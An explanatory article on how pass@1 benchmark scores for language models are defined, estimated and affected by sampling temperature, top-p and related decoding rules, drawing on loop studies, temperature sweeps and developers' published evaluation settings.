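# Pass@1 Scores under Sampling Temperature: How One-Attempt Benchmark Results Are Produced, Compared and Reproduced

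## What a pass@1 score measures

Pass@1 (read "pass at one") is the share of a benchmark's problems that a language model solves, on average, when it gets one attempt at each. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems whose answers can be checked automatically. Pass@1 is a common headline figure for models that do competition mathematics, science questions or programming. For example, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had a pass@1 of 79.8% on the 2024 edition of an American mathematics contest and 71.5% on a set of doctoral-level science questions. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write a long chain of working before its answer.

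Pass@1 is defined as an average because a language model normally picks its words partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Pass@1 is the average of the model's probabilities of solving each problem. Those probabilities can't be observed directly, so a published score is an estimate from some number of attempts.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each step, it takes the problem plus whatever it has written so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A program turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the program picks a token that marks the end or the output reaches a length limit. A sample is one complete output for one problem. DeepSeek let R1 write up to 32,768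 tokens, so a single sample can involve many thousands of picks, each dependent on all the earlier ones.

The main control on how the program picks is the temperature, $T$, which divides the scores before they become probabilities. If token $j$ has score $u_j$, its probability is

$$P(j)=\frac{\exp(u_j/T)}{\sum_m \exp(u_m/T)}$$

At $T=1$, the sampler uses the model's own probabilities. For any other positive temperature, it uses those probabilities raised to the power $1/T$ and rescaled to sum to one. Suppose there are three possible tokens, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At $T=0.5$ the power is 2, so the probabilities are squared to give 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, then divided by their sum, 0.46, to give about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Low temperatures therefore favour the most likely tokens. At $T=2$ the distribution is much flatter, with probabilities of about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19.

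Top-p works differently: it removes unlikely tokens altogether. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, introduced it under the name nucleus sampling. They had found that methods which search for the most probable text fall into repetitive loops, while sampling from the full vocabulary produces incoherent text, and they blamed the incoherence on a tail of tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up often. For a threshold $q$ (the "p" in the name), top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens $V_q$ whose probabilities sum to at least $q$, and rescales what is left:

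$$\sum_{j\in V_q}P(j)\ \ge\ q,\qquad P'(j)=\frac{P(j)}{\sum_{m\in V_q}P(m)}\ \text{ for } j\in V_q$$

Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at $T=1$. A top-p threshold of 0.8 keeps the first two, because the first alone is below the threshold, and rescales their probabilities to 0.67 and 0.33. The effect of top-p also depends on temperature, because inference software commonly applies the temperature first. A top-p of 0.95 keeps all three tokens at $T=1$, where the top two sum to only 0.9, but removes the third at $T=0.5$, where the top two sum to 0.98.

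The formula is undefined at a temperature of 0 because it would divide by zero, so software treats that setting as greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. The formula approaches greedy decoding as $T$ shrinks. At $T=0.1$, the token with a probability of 0.6 at $T=1$ already has a probability of 99.9%. Greedy decoding does not necessarily find the most likely complete text, because a likely first token can lead to unlikely continuations.

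Temperature, top-p and similar controls are called the decoding settings. A random number generator produces the draws, and the seed is the number that starts it. In principle, the same seed with the same arithmetic repeats the same draws, but an outside tester often cannot rely on this. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a study of how much reasoning results vary between runs, reports that most of the model providers it used do not let users set a seed, and that setting one does not guarantee identical outputs even where a provider allows it.

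### How a program decides that an answer is right

Checkers in mathematics and science usually compare only the final answer. This works well for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, because every answer is a whole number. *The First Impression Problem* (2025), a study of overthinking in reasoning models, uses a problem of this kind. A number is "b-eautiful" if it has two digits in base $b$ and those digits sum to its square root. For example, 81 is b-eautiful in base 13, where it is written 63, because 6 + 3 = 9. The problem asks for the smallest base with more than ten such numbers. The answer is 211, and a checker only has to compare that with the model's final answer.

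Scoring multiple-choice questions requires a program that finds the chosen letter in the response. In *Reproducing Dataset Evaluation Results from Large Language Model (LLM) Papers (Technical Reports)*, the instructions for the evaluation tool AISBench use a text pattern that looks for the word "Answer", a colon and a letter from A to D. The pattern finds no answer in a response that never states its choice in that form, however good its reasoning is.

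Code benchmarks check a sample by running it. HumanEval, which OpenAI released with its early code-writing model Codex, gives the model the first line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do, and the model writes the rest. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes the 164 hand-written problems, which have an average of 7.7 unit tests each (small programs that call the function and compare its output with the correct one). A sample passes only if it passes every test. SWE-bench Verified also uses tests, but on real software. Each problem starts from a bug report or feature request in an open-source Python project, and the model has to change the project's code using a scaffold (a program that gives it tools and lets it act over many steps). Some of the hidden tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue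 is fixed, and others check that the change hasn't broken something else.

| Benchmark | Problems | Content | One problem is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 30 a year | contest mathematics, whole-number answers | 3.3 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | mathematics at five levels of difficulty | 0.2 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | doctoral-level physics, chemistry and biology, four options | 0.5 points |
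| HumanEval | 164 | short Python functions | 0.6 points |
| LiveCodeBench | depends on the dates chosen | programming-contest problems | varies |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | issues in real Python projects | 0.2 points |

Benchmark size matters when comparing two scores. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, few enough that *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of whether models' written reasoning is faithful, gave all of them to each of its twelve models. LiveCodeBench has no single size because evaluators choose problems from a range of dates, so two LiveCodeBench scores can be based on different problems. DeepSeek, for example, used problems from August 2024 to January 2025.

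A checker's verdict can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved over 64 runs. Engineers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One problem's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or task details from memory. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. SWE-bench Verified is still useful for studying how much scores vary from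 run to run, because its flawed tests are the same in every run, but it is much less trusted as a measure of programming skill.

### The success probability

Fix a model, its decoding settings, a prompt and a checker. Each problem then has a success probability: the chance that one sample passes. Write it $p_i$ for problem $i$. Pass@1 over a benchmark of $N$ problems is the mean of these:

$$\text{pass@1}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i$$

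Chen and colleagues printed three HumanEval problems with the chance that a sample from their largest Codex model solves each. A function that adds one to every number in a list has a success probability of 0.9. Summing the odd numbers that sit in even positions of a list has 0.17, and unscrambling a string whose letters another function has rotated in groups of three has 0.005. (These are estimates too. The paper drew 200 samples per problem to compute its pass rates, and one success in 200 gives 0.005, so the true value could easily be a few times smaller or larger.)

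Together, the three problems make a tiny benchmark with a pass@1 of (0.9 + 0.17 + 0.005) / 3, or 35.8%. A run is one pass over the benchmark with one sample per problem, so it can only score 0, 33, 67 or 100%. Given the solve probabilities, a run scores 0% about 8% of the time, 33% about 76% of the time, 67% about 16% of the time and 100% less than 0.1% of the time. No single run can score 35.8%, but that is the expected score across runs.

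Drawing more samples per problem gives a finer estimate of pass@1. If $c$ of a problem's $n$ samples pass, $c/n$ estimates $p_i$, and the average of $c/n$ over all problems estimates pass@1. With ten samples each, our three problems might give 9, 2 and 0 successes, or 11 out of 30 (36.7%). This estimate is called avg@n, and it equals the mean of the $n$ single-run scores. On AIME, the score from one run moves in steps of 3.3 points. With 64 samples per problem, there are 1,920 attempts and the steps shrink to about 0.05 points. The remaining noise is larger than one of these steps, but it falls as $n$ grows.

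### Where the metric came from, and its relatives

The idea of scoring code by attempts comes from Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) at Stanford University. *SPoC* translated line-by-line descriptions of programs into C++ and measured "success rate at B", the fraction of test cases for which the system found an accepted program within B trials. The system generated candidate translations for each line and searched through the combinations from most to least probable, rather than sampling at random. A budget of 100 trials raised the success rate from about a quarter to 44.7%. Chen and colleagues kept the budget but replaced the search with random sampling from a language model. They called their measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples solves a problem, averaged over problems. Pass@1 is the case where $k = 1$.

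For a single problem with success probability $p$, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$. If $c$ of $n$ samples pass, using $c/n$ as the estimate of $p$ in this formula gives a result that is too low on average. For example, suppose $p=0.5$ and $k=2$, so the true value is 0.75, and $p$ is estimated from two samples. The formula gives 0 when neither sample passes (a quarter of the time), 0.75 when one passes (half the time) and 1 when both pass (a quarter of the time), for an average of 0.625. The error arises because $(1-p)^k$ is a curved function of $p$, so overestimates and underestimates of $p$ do not cancel out in the result. Chen and colleagues found that the gap persists even with more than five times as many samples as $k$, so a model can appear to improve just because it was sampled more.

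Their remedy, for $n \ge k$, is

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over problems. The lower binomial counts the ways to choose $k$ of the $n$ samples, and the upper one counts the choices that contain only failures. The ratio is thus the fraction of all groups of $k$ in which nothing passed. Any one group fails completely with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the fraction has that value on average, and the estimator is unbiased. In the example above it gives 0, 1 and 1 in the three cases, which averages to the correct 0.75. At $k=1$ it becomes $1-(n-c)/n$, which is just $c/n$. The tempting formula also gives $c/n$ at $k=1$, so the bias never touches pass@1.

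Pass@k suits a user who can test several attempts and keep whichever works. A customer-service agent is in a different position, because it has to get things right every time. For this Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark in which a model handles simulated shop and airline customers, introduced pass^k ("pass hat k"): the chance that all $k$ samples solve a problem, averaged over problems. Its unbiased estimator mirrors the other one:

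$$\widehat{\text{pass}^{\wedge}k}=\binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

This too reduces to $c/n$ at $k=1$, so pass^1 and pass@1 are the same number.

Both formulas apply to individual problems, so it is a mistake to put the benchmark's overall pass@1 into them. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample. If every problem had that same probability, ten samples would solve about 97% of them, but the measured pass@10 was 46.8%. Chen and colleagues found that higher temperatures help at larger $k$, so their settings are unlikely to explain the shortfall. The probabilities vary widely between problems, and retries help little on those the model almost never solves. The same variation makes pass^k higher than the overall pass@1 would predict. Yao and colleagues measured about 61% for GPT-4o on the shop tasks with one trial and about 25% for eight successes out of eight, where a uniform 61% would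 have given only 2%.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general result that when attempts share a hidden condition that affects their chance of success, the average of $p^k$ is at least the $k$th power of the average $p$. In a benchmark, the problem itself is one such condition. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the customer-service test to Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency by dividing pass^k by pass@1, with $k=3$. Our three HumanEval problems have a pass^3 of 24.5%, so the ratio is 0.68. A model with a 35.8% chance of solving each problem would have the same pass@1 but a ratio of 0.13.

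All of these estimators also assume that the attempts do not affect one another. For models that act on the world, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states that earlier attempts must leave the external state unchanged for later ones. If an agent cancels a flight booking in its first attempt and nobody restores the database, it faces a different problem in the second.

### Three quantities under one name

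Papers put the label "pass@1" on three different measurements.

The most common way to estimate pass@1, at least for coding agents, is a single sampled run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that most papers in that field define pass@1 as a probability and then run the agent once per task. The single-run score is an unbiased but noisy estimate of pass@1. In the paper's experiments, it varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run.

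DeepSeek's pass@1 averages 64 samples per problem for AIME and GPQA Diamond, 16 for MATH-500 and 8 for LiveCodeBench, all at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. AISBench's documentation notes that this is really avg@n. The average estimates the same quantity as a single sampled run, with less noise. In DeepSeek's formula, $p_i$ is 1 if the $i$-th response to a question was correct and 0 otherwise, and $k$ is the number of responses averaged. "k = 64" therefore means that 64 responses were averaged, not that the model had 64 chances to succeed.

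Greedy decoding changes what pass@1 measures. It leaves no random choice, so each problem's success probability is in principle either 0 or 1, and the score is the fraction of problems for which the model's one output is correct. A problem that a model solves in 17% of samples may count as fully solved or as unsolved under greedy decoding. Chen and colleagues reported pass@1 with greedy decoding (temperature 0) for one version of Codex, for which that setting worked best, and at a temperature of 0.2 for another.

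The difference between greedy and sampled scores varies widely by model. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) scored the same trained models with one greedy sample per problem and with four samples at a temperature of 0.6. For models built on Qwen2.5-Math, the averages agreed to within 1.7 points. For those built on DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a small reasoning model, they differed by 12 to 18 points because greedy decoding made the model repeat itself endlessly. DeepSeek had given repetition as a reason for not evaluating R1 greedily, and *Light-R1* (2025), an open project to train similar models, also replaced greedy evaluation with 64 samples per problem.

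Some papers still report greedy scores. *A State-Transition Framework for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses greedy decoding in its main experiment, partly for reproducibility, and reports a pass@1 from 32 sampled runs in an appendix, where both its model and the baseline score higher. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) tabulates the settings behind the AIME 2024 scores of some twenty open models. The number of samples behind "pass@1" ranged from 1 to 64, and the temperature from 0 to 0.7. Two entries, both versions of the model s1.1, combine a temperature of 0 with 64 samples per problem, which in principle produces the same text 64 times.

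## How temperature and top-p change accuracy

Temperature and top-p change the probability of every token the sampler could pick, so they also change the chance that the finished sample is correct. Accuracy can fall if the temperature is too high, because the sampler picks too many unlikely tokens and the output contains more errors or turns into nonsense. It can also fall if the temperature is too low, because reasoning models often repeat themselves until they run out of tokens. Most models have a range in between where the average score moves by only a few points, but the width and position of that range vary by model.

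### Why high temperatures cause errors

A long answer gives a model many chances to go wrong. Suppose an answer is 5,000 tokens long and each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an error that makes the answer wrong, such as a wrong digit. The chance of finishing without such an error is $0.9999^{5000}$, or about 61%. Halving the error rate per token raises this to about 78%.

A small change in temperature can change accuracy substantially. Suppose that at $T=1$ the correct token has a probability of 0.9999 and a single wrong token has the other 0.0001. Lowering the temperature to 0.93 halves the wrong token's probability to 0.00005, while raising it to 1.3 increases it to about 0.0008. If every position in a 5,000-token answer were like this, only about 1.5% of answers sampled at $T=1.3$ would contain no wrong token.

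Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of wrong tokens, which makes high temperatures worse. Suppose 10,000 wrong tokens share that 0.0001 equally. Their combined probability is about 0.007 at $T=1.3$ and about 0.5 at $T=2$. Top-p with a threshold of 0.95 removes all of them at $T=1.5$, because the correct token still has a probability of 0.956. At $T=1.6$ that probability falls to 0.909, and top-p keeps about 4,500 wrong tokens as well.

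Real models show the same jump. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, counted the tokens that top-p kept at each step while ten open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) wrote long texts. With a threshold of 0.9, the median was 2 tokens at $T=1$ and about 90,000 at $T=2$.

Slips matter most where only one token is right. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) sorted tokens by entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Most tokens had low entropy, and these were often word endings, code fragments or parts of formulas. A minority had high entropy, and the study calls these "forking tokens" because they can lead the reasoning in different directions. On AIME problems, it used one temperature for the highest-entropy fifth of tokens and another for the rest,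 and concluded that forking tokens need extra randomness.

*ReSET* (2026) tried a similar split on a reasoning model compressed by storing its numbers less precisely. Lowering the temperature for low-entropy tokens consistently raised accuracy. Changing it for high-entropy tokens made little difference, though moderate increases helped somewhat. An ordinary temperature setting applies to both kinds of token, so a value low enough to prevent wrong digits also narrows the model's choice of approach.

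The 61% calculation assumes that no slip can be repaired, which is a poor assumption for reasoning models because they often check their results and redo those that look wrong. If a model repairs nine slips in ten, the chance of a fatal slip falls to 1 in 100,000 per token, and 95% of 5,000-token answers contain no fatal slip. But reasoning models also write much longer answers, and at 30,000 tokens the share falls to 74%. Since longer answers increase the effect of temperature while self-correction reduces it, this calculation alone is not enough to predict how much accuracy a reasoning model loses.

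Accuracy also depends on how a badly sampled token affects the text after it. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen fairly small open-weight models at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 with no top-p. "Thinking" mode, in which some models write long working before they answer, was switched off. One test used 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with ten options per question, and took three samples per question. When temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost between 17 and 38 points, and the other seven lost at most 10.

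In the six fragile models, the share of outputs that hit the token limit or contained no readable answer rose by 26 to 78 points, while the share that gave a wrong answer did not rise. For three of the six, the outputs that finished at temperature 1.3 were about as accurate as greedy decoding on the same questions. So accuracy fell mainly because the text became incoherent before it reached an answer, not because a wrong digit led to a wrong answer. Training also affects how easily this happens. Two of the models share a base and differ only in their later training, but one lost 38 points and the other 19.

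### Why very low temperatures cause loops

Greedy decoding avoids errors caused by random sampling, but it can get stuck in a loop during a long chain of reasoning. It always picks the most likely next token, so it keeps repeating text for as long as another repetition is the most likely continuation.

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, measured how often reasoning models loop. They ran nine open models on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, drawing 20 samples per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a sample as looping if it repeated a 30-token passage at least 20 times. All nine models looped under greedy decoding, and they looped less often as the temperature rose.

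| Model | Samples that looped at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

The number in most of the names is the model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers it learns in training. Within a family, smaller models looped more. The two OpenThinker3 models were trained to imitate QwQ-32B but looped far more often, which Pipis and colleagues attribute to imperfect learning.

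They explain this with a simple example. Suppose a reasoning model can either take a useful step or restate a fact it has already written, and that in its training text the useful step came next 70% of the time and the restatement 30%. If the model can't tell the useful step from four other plausible ones, training spreads the 70% over all five, giving each 14%. Restating the fact is easy to learn, so it keeps its 30%. Greedy decoding then restates the fact every time. With sampling at $T=1$, the model has a 14% chance of taking the useful step each time it returns to this point.

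One AIME problem randomly groups twelve letters into six two-letter words and asks for the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. OpenThinker3-1.5B, decoded greedily, began well but then endlessly repeated that each word is its two letters in order. Pipis and colleagues cut the output just before the loop, drew 50 continuations from that point, and used GPT-5 to judge whether each contained a useful insight. At $T=0.7$, 1 of the small model's 50 continuations did, compared with 34 of 50 from QwQ-32B. At $T=1$, the counts were 8 and 32. The higher temperature helped the small model escape the loop, but it was still far less likely than the larger model to find a useful step.

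A loop lowers accuracy only if the model would otherwise have solved the problem, so the drop in percentage points is usually smaller than the loop rate. Most of the models looped more often on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B, for example, looped on 51% of samples for hard problems and 13% for easy ones. The Phi-4 models were an exception, and often found the answer but then got stuck repeating a sentence about presenting it.

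*Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) measured accuracy and looping in Qwen3 models compressed to two bits per number. Moving the 32-billion-parameter model from greedy decoding to a temperature of 0.6 reduced the share of outputs that looped from 28.8% to 18.0% and raised accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0%. The average output length fell from 10,248 tokens to 7,325. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 16–17% at both settings because almost all its outputs looped or reached the token limit.

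### Why repeated attempts favour a higher temperature

Higher temperatures also make samples more varied, which can raise pass@k when $k$ is large. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and at a low temperature the model always solves the first and never the second. Pass@1 and pass@100 are both 50%. If a higher temperature changes the success probabilities to 0.8 and 0.05, pass@1 falls to 42.5%, but pass@100 rises to 99.7%, because 100 attempts with a 5% chance each almost always include a success.

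Codex followed this pattern, with a best temperature of 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A temperature tuned for many attempts can therefore be a bad choice for pass@1. Such a low temperature suited Codex partly because it wrote short functions without a long chain of reasoning, so it had less opportunity to loop than a reasoning model.

### What the sweeps found, and why they disagree

A temperature sweep tests the same model on the same problems at several temperatures. Studies from 2024 mostly used models that gave short answers. La Rosa reports that Renze and Guven found no effect of temperature between 0 and 1 on multiple-choice problems. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) evaluated several models on seven common benchmarks and, according to La Rosa, found that the gap between greedy decoding and sampling varies by model.

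Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine small reasoning models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on AIME 2024, 40 contest problems from AMC 2023, and MATH-500. They varied the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 with top-p at 0.9, then varied top-p from 0 to 1 with the temperature at 0.8. Average scores moved by up to 15 points with temperature and up to 8 points with top-p. Higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy but made scores less stable, while higher top-p values generally improved accuracy without making scores less stable.

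Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, tested four Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, at thirteen temperatures from 0 to 1.2. They drew 1,024 samples per problem at each temperature above 0. Their benchmarks were AIME 2024 and 2025, the hardest MATH-500 problems, LiveCodeBench, and Hi-ToM, which tests reasoning about what characters in a story believe. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the average score on each benchmark was nearly identical across temperatures.

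| Sweep | Models | Temperatures | Samples per problem at each setting | Effect on average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | nine small reasoning models | 0 to 1 | 10 (3 on MATH-500) | up to 15 points |
| Wu and colleagues | four small Qwen3 models | 0 to 1.2 | 1,024 (1 at T = 0) | nearly none for the 4B model |
| La Rosa | thirteen models, thinking off | 0.7, 1.0, 1.3 | 3 | 10 points or less for seven models, 17–38 for six |

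The type of model explains much of the difference. All six 1.5-billion-parameter models in Hochlehnert and colleagues' sweep are either R1-Distill-1.5B, which looped on 76% of its greedy AIME samples, or models that other groups trained further from it. The low end of the sweep therefore includes settings at which these models are likely to loop, and moving away from those settings should raise their scores a lot.

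The Qwen3 models in the other sweep were probably writing short answers. Wu and colleagues never say that thinking mode was off in the main sweep, but they mention switching it on only for a separate comparison with another model, and they describe their method as generating relatively short outputs. The scores are also consistent with short answers, since the largest model solved only 60% of AIME 2025 problems at a temperature of 0.6, even when one correct answer in 1,024 attempts was enough. Shorter outputs leave less room for slips and loops, so the flat averages may not hold for the same models with thinking on.

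With 10 runs of 30 AIME problems, part of an apparent temperature effect is sampling noise, the difference between runs that comes only from random token choice. This noise is largest when the model has a 50% chance of solving each problem. In that case, eleven temperature settings with the same true accuracy would typically show a gap of about 9 points between the best and worst averages. The real noise is smaller because most problems don't have a 50% chance of being solved, but the 15-point swing is the largest among many combinations of model and benchmark, so some of it is probably noise. With 1,024 samples per problem, the same calculation gives a gap of less than 1 point, so a flat line in that sweep is good evidence that temperature made little difference.

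Small sweeps can easily show a temperature effect where none exists. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports 49, 50, 50 and 46 correct answers out of 156 at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. Its conclusion that moderate temperatures beat greedy decoding rests on one extra correct answer. If each attempt had a 32% chance of success, the count would typically vary by about six from one set of 156 attempts to the next.

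La Rosa used only three samples per question, but the losses in the six fragile models are too large for noise to explain, and the rise in unfinished outputs is further evidence that they are real. In the same sweep, six of the robust models were also run with top-p and three similar rules. At temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, the largest gain over plain sampling was 3.3 points, and almost every difference was within 3 points of zero. On the fragile models given the same comparison, all four rules raised accuracy at 1.3, and the best rule for each model and task brought the score back to within six points of its level at 0.7. Top-p therefore matters mainly at temperatures high enough to reduce accuracy.

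### Recent reasoning models

The 2026 sweeps include newer models with thinking on. Roush and colleagues tested open-weight models at temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.3, with two samples per problem and a limit of 32,000 tokens. They tried top-p at 0.95 and several newer rules for removing unlikely tokens.

Top-nσ keeps tokens whose scores are within one standard deviation of the highest score. Temperature divides every score by the same number, which scales the gaps and the standard deviation by the same factor, so this rule keeps the same tokens at every temperature. P-less keeps a token only if its probability is at least the chance that two random draws from the same distribution would match. At $T=1$, only one token passed this test on 93% of steps in the researchers' long-text experiments, which makes P-less close to greedy decoding.

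| Benchmark and models | Rule | T = 0.6 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME and HMMT 2025–26, six models | top-p 0.95 | 42.4% | 37.5% | 27.4% |
| | top-nσ | 41.2% | 39.6% | 40.2% |
| | P-less | 31.2% | 33.1% | 37.5% |
| AIME 2025–26 and hardest MATH-500, four models | top-p 0.95 | 57.2% | 57.1% | 39.2% |
| | top-nσ | 57.4% | 58.2% | 57.9% |
| | P-less | 43.6% | 46.4% | 51.2% |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.8-27B | top-p 0.95 | 62.0% | 60.9% | 50.6% |
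| | top-nσ | 63.4% | 63.7% | 63.4% |
| | P-less | 62.0% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.6-27B | top-p 0.95 | 52.0% | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| | top-nσ | 52.9% | 51.4% | 50.3% |
| | P-less | 46.3% | 45.4% | 49.7% |

**Mathematics.** Both kinds of failure appear in the first two groups of rows. HMMT is a student contest run by Harvard and MIT. With top-p, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 lowered accuracy by 4.9 points on one set of problems and barely changed it on the other, and raising it again to 1.3 lowered accuracy by 10 and 18 points. With P-less, accuracy rose with temperature on both sets, because a higher temperature let in a second token more often and helped the models avoid loops. The effect of temperature on these models therefore depended on which tokens top-p or P-less removed.

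Greedy decoding scored 30.6% on the first set and 42.1% on the second, and 50–61% of its outputs ended in a loop. Top-p at a temperature of 1.3 scored slightly lower on both sets, although Roush and colleagues call greedy decoding the worst option on both.

**Code.** Chen and colleagues' best temperature of 0.2 for pass@1 doesn't carry over to current reasoning models. Qwen3.8-27B scored between 61% and 64% with every sampling rule at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0. Each score comes from 350 samples, two for each of 175 problems, so differences of a point or two mean little. At 1.3 the score fell only with top-p, by 10 points. When top-p and top-nσ disagreed on a sample at that temperature, top-nσ was right 53 times and top-p 8 times.

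Qwen3.6-27B lost less, falling from 52.0% to 46.3% with top-p. Its result is harder to interpret because the model ran out of tokens on 44–53% of samples at every setting, which caused many of the failures. Coding agents, which run many commands in a row, are more sensitive to high temperatures than models that write a single program.

There is less evidence for science questions. Pipis and colleagues repeated part of their experiment on GPQA Diamond, with four samples per question at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Smaller models again looped more, and models that had learned from a larger model again looped much more than that model did. This suggests that greedy decoding is a bad choice for small reasoning models on science questions too.

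La Rosa used multiple-choice questions, the same format as GPQA, but the original 50 were all about business. When three models were tested on a second set of 50 questions from all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects, Llama-3.1-8B, one of the fragile models, again lost much more accuracy than the others. Qwen3-8B lost 10 points with thinking on, but that test used only 25 questions, too few to say much about reasoning models in general.

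The order in which software applies temperature and top-p can also change accuracy. Unlike most inference software, llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, applies top-p first by default. Top-p then selects tokens using the model's original probabilities, so a high temperature can't add more tokens to the selection. Roush and colleagues tested both orders on LongProc, a benchmark of long structured outputs such as tables. At a temperature of 1.5 and a top-p of 0.95, two Qwen3.5 models averaged 1% with temperature first and 25% with top-p first. The order matters much less at ordinary temperatures. La Rosa found that reversing it changed accuracy by at most 4 points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0.

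### Problems that favour different temperatures

Average accuracy can stay flat across temperatures while accuracy on individual problems changes. Wu and colleagues found that the best temperature for Qwen3-4B differed from one AIME problem to the next. On one 2025 problem, the model was almost certain to find a solution within 128 samples at a temperature of 1.1, but needed 256 at 0.7. They also compared 1,024 samples at a single temperature of 0.6 with 1,024 samples at every temperature from 0.1 to 1.2, plus a greedy one. Averaged over the four models and five benchmarks, the share of problems solved at least once was 7.3 percentage points higher with the range of temperatures.

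Whether a model occasionally solves a very hard problem has almost no effect on its pass@1 score. For example, when asked for the number of zeros of $\sin(7\pi\sin 5x)$ between 0 and $2\pi$, Qwen3-4B answered correctly in 2 of 1,024 samples at a temperature of 0.7 and in none at 0.9. Those two successes add less than 0.01 points to an AIME score. Most of the score comes from easier problems, which the model solves often at any temperature in the range.

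Those counts are also weak evidence that the problem is solvable only at certain temperatures. If the true success probability were 1 in 1,000 at both temperatures, 1,024 samples would contain no successes about 36% of the time and two or more about 27% of the time. The comparison that found the 7.3-point gain also gave one side about twelve times as many samples. Wu and colleagues checked this for Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025 by drawing 13,312 samples per problem at a single temperature. The model reached the right final answer on some additional problems, but GPT-5 judged the reasoning invalid, so the researchers counted those answers as lucky guesses. That check supports a real temperature effect for one model on 30 problems, but the evidence for the other models and benchmarks is weaker.

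*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) measured how each problem's success probability changes with temperature, typically drawing 1,500 samples per problem at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2. The models were Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-OSS 20B, and the benchmarks were LiveCodeBench, MATH-500 and Hi-ToM. The patterns were similar across all of them, and the temperature ranges in which a model can solve different problems efficiently typically overlapped. When these ranges overlap, a single temperature can be close to the best for most problems even if their exact optima differ.

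## Choosing the decoding settings

A tester must choose a temperature and top-p before sampling. Four policies are common: one setting for every model, the setting each developer recommends, a setting tuned for each model, or the vendor's fixed default. Two testers who follow different policies can publish different scores for the same model even if neither makes a mistake.

### What developers of open models did in 2025

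The 21 open models whose AIME 2024 settings Hochlehnert and colleagues tabulated fall into five groups.

| Temperature | Top-p | Samples per problem | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 5 to 64 | four R1-Distill models, seven models trained further from the smallest of them |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 5 | OpenThinker-32B, Bespoke-Stratos (two sizes) |
| 0.4 | 0.95 | 4 | LIMR |
| 0 | 1 or not listed | 1 or 64 | s1.1 (two sizes), LIMO, Oat-Zero (two sizes) |
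| not listed | not listed | not listed | MiniMath-R1-1.5B |

Groups that build on an existing model often keep its decoding settings. The first row includes seven models that other groups built on R1-Distill-1.5B, and all seven use DeepSeek's temperature and top-p, although the number of samples varies.

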